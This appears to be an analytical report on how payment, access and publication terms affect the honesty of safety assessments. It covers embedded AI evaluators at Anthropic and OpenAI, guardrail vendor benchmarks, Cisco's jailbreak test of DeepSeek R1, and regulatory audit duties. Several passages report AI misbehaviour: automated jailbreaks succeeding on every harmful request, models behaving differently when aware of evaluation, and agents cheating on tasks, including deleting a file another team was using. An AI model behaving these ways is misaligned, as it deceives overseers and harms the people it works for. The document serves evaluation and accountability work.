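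Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the audits were unreliable. Low prices may explain why. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and some reports reportedly cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

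The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and chose 233 at random for a new one, which worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
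- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges weren't eligible to audit this class of plant, so they weren't competing for the work.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

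Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, so they did not look suspiciously good. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's work across the two groups, they found more truthful reporting under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

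About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. These plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit and could have a plant's electricity cut off.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A bribe can easily undermine higher pay if nobody checks the readings. Back-checks do little if auditors can still win clients by being known as lenient, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. Their argument is mostly reasoning, although the second-year data give some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

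Back-checks can make an auditor's leniency more likely to be discovered, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. In the earlier red-team example, raising the chance of discovery from one in 20 to one in five would cut the penalty needed from $600,000 to $150,000.

### Bond ratings and vehicle inspections

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The big American agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings, but later switched to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for four years issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

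Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's. When investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. Greater optimism at S&P about bonds in general would be a poor explanation for that pattern.

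But a higher rating may also be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that, after the change, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies paid by investors. It interprets the higher ratings as containing better information. A plausible reason is that companies tell more to an agency they have hired. An agency could easily learn more about its clients and still give the more valuable ones the benefit of the doubt. The same may be true of an AI assessor who works inside a lab.

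Changing the payer doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that participants' ratings were biased towards what the paying investor would prefer, given its position in the company. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating.

Competition between testers can make leniency worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more local competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. The researchers didn't assign competitors at random, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat trial. But it gives reason to doubt that AI assessment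 will become more honest just because more firms offer it, since a lab with more assessors to choose from can more easily replace a strict one.

### The terms at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety evidence is too sensitive to publish, so an outside body will examine it and share reasoned conclusions. It also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace and could require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

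METR had already been working inside Anthropic since August, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent about eleven weeks on the assessment and held some 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. That is roughly 140 working days of effort, about the same as Ofcom's estimate for testing one children's chatbot for one type of harm.

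METR has been willing to publish conclusions that Anthropic might not have liked. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For an earlier risk report, METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews and said it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report. These examples show that METR has so far been able to criticise Anthropic in public and keep its access, though they are too few to show that it is never lenient.

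The redactions are a bigger problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern on this subject. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected. Readers therefore know how much is missing but can't check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence well.

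Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client, but it also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it commercial reasons beyond the evaluation fee to stay on good terms with a leading model maker.

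### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI published its expectations of outside assessors before it signed the new agreements. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four priority areas and seven principles, one of which gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such delays are normal in computer security and can protect users, but they can also let a company announce a problem and its fix together, or launch a product before the problem is made public.

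OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, names four pilot assessors whose work differs considerably: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member involved and decides on each request for more access. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This last restriction is serious because the public has few other ways to learn about those models. The full findings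 go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Requiring confirmation may keep false rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over its staff's testimony.

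METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) OpenAI has defined the overall subject, and METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access.

Goodfire's position is closest to that of a vendor. It will use its own software to study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can make improvements. It will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but a possible sale would still give any assessor an unusually strong reason to please the company it assesses.

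Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of that promise. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

### Who owns the report

In an ordinary commercial red-teaming contract, the client pays, defines the scope and owns the report. The pharmacy chain could show the report to its insurer, use it to fix the chatbot or do nothing with it, and the vendor usually couldn't object in public. This arrangement makes sense when the purpose is to find faults, because a client may let testers see more if it knows they won't publish.

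A client can mislead the public by publishing only a favorable report as proof of safety, even if every tester is honest. Suppose a company hires three red teams, each with an independent 50% chance of finding a serious fault. The chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, and the company can then publish only that team's report. Giving testers the right to publish, or at least to disclose that a test took place, can therefore matter as much as their honesty.

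OpenAI's earlier agreements with assessors were fairly close to commercial contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts that call the assessor a "Supplier" and treat both its work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. The assessor could use its work for non-commercial research, but needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.

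| | OpenAI's 2025 agreements | Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Offered to every assessor | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | None, but Anthropic gave free use of its models |
| Access | Models intended for release, with more where the test needs it | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on further requests | Comparable to an employee's |
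| Control over the text | OpenAI reviews and approves publications | OpenAI can request redactions | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Public disclosure of limits | The terms are confidential unless OpenAI agrees | Transluce can report refused requests and redactions that affected its conclusions | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them |

The 2026 terms are better for the public. A company whose approval is required can quietly suppress a report, but if it can only redact the report, readers may learn of the redactions. The table covers only two of the new arrangements, both with nonprofit assessors that negotiated over publication. A commercial red team that needs next year's contract may not be able to get the same terms.

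### How much of the Gujarat remedy AI has adopted

AI companies haven't adopted random assignment. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors, and OpenAI also approves Transluce's individual staff, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but the company being assessed still decides. Random assignment would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Anthropic and OpenAI have named six current assessors between them, and these aren't interchangeable, since a specialist in biological weapons can't simply replace a team that studies deception.

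Pooled pay is mostly absent too. METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict by working without a fee, but they still rely on the companies for computing resources and, above all, for access. METR lists access and tokens among the things AI companies have provided. An assessor that exists to study frontier models has a reason to stay on good terms with the few companies that build them. Pooled pay would not remove this pressure unless someone other than the lab could also guarantee access.

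The published terms also don't include back-checks like those in Gujarat, where a second team repeats a random sample of the first team's measurements. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, but nobody routinely checks METR's work in the same way. OpenAI's board committee will see Transluce's full findings, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance and will read the report without repeating the tests.

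The closest substitute is to publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge the assessor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this would make it harder for companies to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. Cotra helps produce METR's investigations, so the proposal would also expose Cotra's own work to scrutiny. But redactions remove evidence that the proposal depends on. Readers of METR's November assessment can examine only the part of the case that Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

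Gujarat also had a regulator with the power to punish, and pollution fell because plants expected it to act on accurate reports. A voluntary assessment can embarrass an AI company or persuade its managers, but the company can carry on as before unless a law attaches consequences to the result.

### When there is no agreed measure

Unlike a pollution reading, most questions about frontier AI have no unit, no legal limit and no place where a second inspector can repeat the measurement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If a second team arrived at 1.2, nobody could tell from that number whether METR had exaggerated, the second team had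 been lenient, or both had made defensible choices.

Cotra goes further and argues that it's too early to audit the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about it are too vague to confirm or refute and there is no settled way to measure it. On this view, assessors should produce evidence as scientists do, and auditing should follow once there are standards. This seems right for the largest risks, but it makes bias harder to detect, because a lenient scientist can ask easier questions without falsifying anything.

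The analogy works much better for chatbots and guardrails. Suppose a red team reports that 2% of its 1,000 attacks succeeded. A second team can rerun 200 of them, chosen at random, with the same version, settings and judge, and should see about four successes. If it sees 16, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. This check would catch invented or carelessly scored results and cost a fraction of a second full engagement.

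Rerunning the same attacks wouldn't catch a team that had left out the difficult ones. In Gujarat, the rules fixed which pollutants the auditor had to measure, and the back-checkers sampled at the same places. Red teams have much more freedom to choose what they test, so a useful back-check would also need some new attacks, written by people who hadn't seen the first report.

In both fields, behaviour under assessment can also differ from ordinary behaviour. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls just for the day. Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown that AI models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. For AI, the nearest equivalent to an unannounced visit is to examine records of the system in ordinary use. Apollo plans to study how OpenAI uses its own models internally, which is a good argument for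 letting assessors inside. A pharmacy could do something similar by giving a second tester a random sample of its chatbot's real conversations, with customers' personal details removed.

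## What vendors publish about their own products and about AI models

Much of what a buyer can read about a guardrail comes from the company that sells it. Vendors publish benchmark papers, product announcements and reports on other companies' AI models. Many of their numbers are true, but a buyer can't judge them without knowing which messages the vendor tested, where it set the threshold, which rivals it chose for comparison and how much it tuned the product first.

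### The Gate AI benchmark

*GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports on Gate, a filter for prompt injections and jailbreaks. Both authors give addresses at Constellation Network and refer to Gate's scores as their own, so this is a vendor testing its own product. They set out to fix two faults in other vendors' benchmarks: choosing a different threshold for each dataset and not disclosing the threshold.

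Goehausen and Sousa used 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets, nearly all of which already had a published score from a rival. Choosing datasets this way makes comparison possible but favours those that developers have known for some time. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that some of the datasets are almost certainly in the training data of modern models.

The metric depends on the dataset. Three of the 15 datasets with a usable rival score contain only attacks, so the metric is the detection rate. Two contain only harmless prompts, and the metric is the share that the filter lets through. For the other ten it is F1, which combines precision and detection:

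F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

These choices are reasonable. A filter could get a perfect score on the attack-only datasets by flagging everything, but Gate's makers rule this out by applying one threshold to every dataset.

The paper's summary of the rankings lists Gate as first on eight datasets, second on three and third on one. It omits the other three datasets, where the paper's full table shows that Gate came fourth, fifth and seventh.

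Goehausen and Sousa took rivals' scores from research papers and product documentation and didn't run the competing products. The most important difference between Gate and its rivals is probably in training. Goehausen and Sousa divided the prompts into five parts, trained Gate on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The test prompts were therefore new to Gate, but it had learned from other prompts in the same datasets, which gave it an advantage over rivals trained on different material.

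The paper puts an asterisk on scores reported by a rival's own makers and treats them as upper bounds, because the rival may have been trained on the same dataset. Gate's scores have no asterisk, although its makers reported them and did train it on the same datasets. They also ran a stricter test that left one whole dataset out of training at a time, which is closer to what a new client would experience, but the headline figures don't come from that test.

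The abstract says that every comparison adjusts Gate to match the rival's published false positive rate. But most rivals don't publish one, so the main comparisons use Gate's general threshold. Lakera Guard has its own column with results on seven datasets, but the rates are properly matched on only two. Gate scored higher on both. On one of them, ILION-Bench, the matched rate is 29.5%, which means either filter would interrupt almost three in ten harmless messages.

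For other rivals, a second line with matched rates appears only where the adjustment improves Gate's score. On BIPIA, a set of 125 prompts, Gate's F1 was 80.2% and the best rival's was 88.0%. On the second line, Gate leads with 91.9%.

Goehausen and Sousa disclose all of these rules, mostly in table notes, which lets critics examine far more than a percentage on a sales page would. They also list what they didn't test, including attackers who adapt to the filter and specialised language such as clinical notes, which would matter to the pharmacy. The product on sale has extra training on private data, so a client's results may differ from those in the paper.

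### Gate's scores on ordinary traffic

Even accurate scores can mislead if the test set differs greatly from a client's traffic. A baseline in the Gate paper implies that about 73% of its prompts are attacks. A filter that flagged every prompt in such a set would get an F1 of 84%.

The table applies Gate's published rates to the earlier chatbot, which receives a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful. The strict setting limits false positives to 1%, and the loose setting gives the highest F1 on the benchmark.

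| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the benchmark | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| Precision on the benchmark | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| Detection rate | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Harmful messages caught per day | 954 | 989 |
| False alarms per day | 9,990 | 41,958 |
| Precision on the chatbot | 8.7% | 2.3% |
| F1 on the chatbot | 16.0% | 4.5% |

Gate's loose setting scores higher on the benchmark but does much worse on the chatbot, where each day it catches 35 more harmful messages and raises about 32,000 more false alarms. Goehausen and Sousa use the strict setting for their rankings, but a vendor advertising its best F1 would have chosen the loose one. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes the same problem for detectors of attacks on language models in general.

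### Lakera's false positive rate

Lakera advertises a false positive rate "as low as 0.1–0.2%". Goehausen and Sousa trace this figure to an internal test, the Challenging Moderation Benchmark, with the product tuned for each customer. In its announcement, Lakera credits the figure to tuning its models on customers' own data, and cites the benchmark for a separate claim that its new moderation model raised 60% fewer false alarms.

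The Gate paper names the wrong test, but it correctly states that a new client wouldn't get this rate from the standard settings and that no third party measured the rate on a public benchmark.

"As low as" describes the best cases, and Lakera doesn't say how many customers got those results or what share of attacks the tuned filter still caught. A lower false positive rate alone doesn't show whether tuning adjusted the filter to what is normal for one client, which would be an improvement, or made it flag less of everything, including attacks.

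Lakera's sales page *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* gives a false positive rate of 0.16% without describing the test. Goehausen and Sousa collected outside measurements of Lakera Guard that are much higher. Its false positive rate was 0.7% on one public dataset, 12.4% and 17.4% on two sets of harmless prompts, and 29.5% on ILION-Bench, which comes from the maker of a competing product. These tests used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the filter, so all of the figures could be correct. For the example chatbot, a rate of 0.16% would mean about 1,600 false alarms a day, compared with about 203,000 at the 20.3% that the BELLS-O researchers found with default settings.

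Lakera also flatters its product by comparing its false positive rate with that of code scanners, which it puts at around 20% for traditional or free tools and 1–3% for well-tuned commercial ones. For code scanners, "false positive rate" often means the share of alerts that are wrong, which is a different ratio. If the example chatbot's filter had a 0.2% false positive rate and a 95% detection rate, it would produce 1,998 false alarms and 950 correct alerts a day, so about 68% of its alerts would be wrong.

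Another claim in the announcement is that accuracy rose by over 200% in languages such as Hindi and Chinese. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if it more than tripled, the old model must have been wrong at least two-thirds of the time on that test.

### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

Vendors also test other companies' models. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model. Within two weeks, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, by then part of Cisco, had tried to jailbreak it.

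On its blog, Cisco described a test of DeepSeek's R1 model. The researchers drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400, and ran a program that searched for ways to make R1 comply with each one. The program succeeded on all 50, for less than $50 in total. SecurityWeek reported that in the same test, the program succeeded on 26% of requests to OpenAI's o1 and 36% to 96% of requests to the other models.

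The gap between R1 and o1 is far too large to be luck. But the next-worst model after R1 gave way on 96% of the requests, resisting only two of the 50. If R1's true rate were also 96%, it would still fail on all 50 about 13% of the time, so the test doesn't show that R1 was weaker than that model. Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with other leading models, which showed "at least partial resistance", a description that covers refusing just two requests out of 50. One reader commented under the post that Llama and GPT-4o hadn't done much better than R1.

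Cisco's 100% figure includes every request for which the program found a jailbreak, however many tries it took, so it applies to a persistent attacker, not an ordinary user who asks once. Press coverage mostly omitted this distinction. Fortune (2025) wrote that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* reported 50 attempts and called R1 the least secure mainstream model to undergo this type of testing.

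Cisco also suggested a cause, writing that DeepSeek's cost-saving training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The experiment couldn't establish this, because it didn't compare versions of R1 trained in different ways. DeepSeek may instead have put little work into safety. Others repeated Cisco's explanation with more certainty. The analyst firm theCUBE Research wrote that the methods appear to have weakened R1's security controls. Capacity Media wrote in *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* that the researchers argued a smaller training budget had compromised the model.

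In its post, Cisco recommended third-party guardrails and said that its testing method resembled the one in AI Defense, a product it sells. The test is good evidence of a weakness in R1, but the researchers didn't repeat the attacks with a guardrail in place, so they didn't show that Cisco's product, or any other, would fix it.

### Gray Swan's ranking of AI models

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a much larger project, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Its results on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks drew the most attention.

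*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan tested each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, running each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by three more OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

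The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order near the top is uncertain, though the gap between the top and the bottom is not. Cheating depends heavily on the task, so a buyer can't assume that GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat on 0.8% of the buyer's own tasks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of about 14% on hacking tasks for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model.

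The tracker's prompt injection figures can easily be distorted when others repeat them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of giving way to at least one of 15 different attacks. Faisal restated this as success in "94.3% of 15 attempts". If the attacks were independent and equally strong, each would have only about a 17% chance of succeeding.

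Gray Swan has ties to the companies it ranks. Faisal reports that it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It is also producing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, leads the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that this committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

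OpenAI's models took the top four places for cheating, which is awkward, but the other results don't look like favouritism. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, where Google's newest models did best. The choice of scenarios could introduce a subtler bias, which outsiders can't easily check for because Gray Swan keeps its test items private, as the first BELLS team mostly did. Gray Swan could let a second team with no lab clients repeat a random sample of the tests, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

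### What the public gains

One advantage of vendors' reports is that they can come out very quickly. Businesses were already adopting R1 when Cisco published its warning, and a slower, more careful study would have come too late to inform many of those decisions. The reports are also public, unlike those from ordinary red-teaming contracts, so readers can question them. Several readers of Cisco's post asked for the test procedure, examples of the answers and a statement of limitations.

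Some vendors can also test on a scale that few academic groups could afford. In a challenge that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. Prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 for each successful attack.

The faults that vendors report are often real. *Security Stress Test*, by the nonprofit FAR.AI, found that a later DeepSeek model refused every openly harmful request but complied in at least 98% of cases when low-skilled attackers used jailbreaks. Cisco had identified the same kind of weakness in R1 more than a year earlier.

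Commercial interest can help, because a company that sells guardrails, as Cisco does, has a reason to look hard for weaknesses in AI models, though it also has a reason to exaggerate them. Gray Swan's incentives are harder to judge, because some of the developers it ranks may also be its customers.

### How vendors' claims reach buyers

Analyst firms can pass on vendors' findings to buyers, as theCUBE Research did in a summary that included the unproven explanation. They also sort products into categories and rate the suppliers in each, as Everest Group does for outsourcers. A buyer who starts from such a rating will probably compare only products in that category, so a shortlist drawn from "AI security" may not include anyone who knows much about suicidal users.

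Vendors also use industry risk lists to sell their products. Lakera says on its sales page that its product is guided by the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs, a list from a nonprofit that publishes common software security risks. The page also cites MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI systems, the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and the EU's AI Act. Vendors may also influence what goes on the lists, since they have expertise to offer and an interest in the result, but showing that would take evidence such as drafts or minutes in which a vendor's proposal changed an entry.

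Buyers can then turn a list into requirements by including it in a procurement questionnaire. Suppose the pharmacy asks each bidder whether its guardrail covers the OWASP list. A vendor could truthfully answer yes, but the list is mostly about security weaknesses, so the pharmacy would learn nothing about how the product handles a question about sleeping tablets. If the pharmacy also asks for the false positive rate, a bidder could truthfully answer "0.16%". The pharmacy would do better to ask for the detection and false positive rates at the same setting, measured on a sample of its own messages before and after tuning.

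Outsiders can only infer how often questionnaires work this way and how any particular report affects a purchase. Gray Swan clearly wants its work to circulate, since it offers journalists ready-made summaries and charts. InternetUA reports that the tracker is partly meant to help businesses judge the risks of deploying particular models, but only buyers' own records could show that a ranking changed a decision. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines public evidence of how AI companies have responded to outside evaluations. A similar study of guardrail buyers would be harder, because an insurer or a pharmacy chain has little reason to publish why it chose one filter over another.

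## What laws, standards and regulators accept as proof

A law can set what counts as evidence of safety for a whole industry, while a procurement questionnaire sets it for only one buyer. A law that requires platforms to publish reports or undergo audits also creates customers for the firms that do this work. The kind of evidence it requires largely determines whether the work goes to an accountant, a software firm or a red team.

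### Appeals, reports and audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly regulates how platforms make decisions about content. Platforms must give users reasons when they remove a post, let them appeal, and publish regular reports on moderation. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks they pose to society and try to reduce them. The DSA requires each of these services to undergo an independent audit every year, and Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) states that the service must pay for it.

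Shulruff and colleagues cite the legal scholar Daphne Keller, who compares such duties to laws on bank transactions or factory safety inspections. The DSA sets no minimum detection rate, so a platform could run an excellent appeals system while its filter misses half the hate speech.

This helps explain why tooling firms gained fewer customers from the DSA than many people expected. A platform can meet a duty of process by keeping better records of what it already does, without a new classifier. The DSA also exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and up to €10 million in turnover from most platform duties, which probably excludes many of the businesses that would otherwise rent a software suite. Some tooling firms have adapted by selling software that writes transparency reports.

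The DSA's audits are meant to provide an outside check on platforms' own figures, which are often incomplete or unreliable. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) traces the long-standing calls for outside verification to doubts about these figures. Under the DSA, the auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommended measures and a timetable (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that the platform must then correct the faults, document the work and undergo a new evaluation.

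Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* reports that auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations in the first round of Digital Services Act (DSA) audits in 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round. Both firms sell these audits, so neither is a neutral judge of whether the system works.

Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that almost all the first audits went to KPMG, Deloitte and EY, and that many of the auditors already had relationships with the platforms. The exceptions were FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found the reports repetitive and not very ambitious, and says that EY audited five of the eight social media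 platforms. For Facebook, EY described the internal processes that keep advertisers from using people's religion or ethnicity to target them. Such a description can establish that a control exists, but a reader would also want to know how often it fails.

The DSA limits conflicts of interest, although platforms choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. In Gujarat, where companies also chose and paid their auditors, the limit was three years, and auditors still filed false reports.

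X's change of auditor is a warning about letting platforms choose and pay their own auditors. FTI's first report on X was fairly critical and included negative opinions on matters that the European Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes that this broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish. X then picked a different auditor for the second round, when most platforms kept theirs. X may have had other reasons, such as price, and one case proves little. But other auditors will have noticed, and theory predicts this kind of pressure when clients pay their testers.

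When most very large platforms released their 2025 risk reports, the Commission was still preparing its first fine on one of them, according to *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025). That December it fined X €120 million for faults that don't depend on how well X's filters detect harm: misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

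### Testing duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating test results, but the EU has postponed much of it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for "high-risk" systems.

| Who must test | What the AI Act requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, and document the work | August 2, 2025 |
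| Makers of high-risk systems for uses such as hiring, credit and education | Test before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | December 2, 2027 |
| Makers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same | August 2, 2028 |

Even after December 2027, most makers in the second row will be able to certify their own systems without an outside assessor. The pharmacy's chatbot probably falls outside all three rows, unless it gives advice specific enough to make it a medical device. The AI Act would mainly require that customers be told they are talking to a machine. The law therefore gives a business like this little reason to hire a red team, and any test it buys will be for its own purposes or its insurer's.

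A code of practice published in 2025 sets out the details for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A company that finds no evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

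The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help with biological weapons, for example. It also gives new assessors a reason to enter the field, since a company would struggle to claim that nobody is qualified if several groups had answered its call. The code lets the company choose its assessor, as do the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

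### Standards for practice, and the UK's plans

In 2025 an international standard adopted the phrase "trust and safety", as Shulruff and Menking (2026) note in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. The standard came from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. The standard groups good practice under five commitments: product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency. Assessors judge how mature a company's practices are under each commitment.

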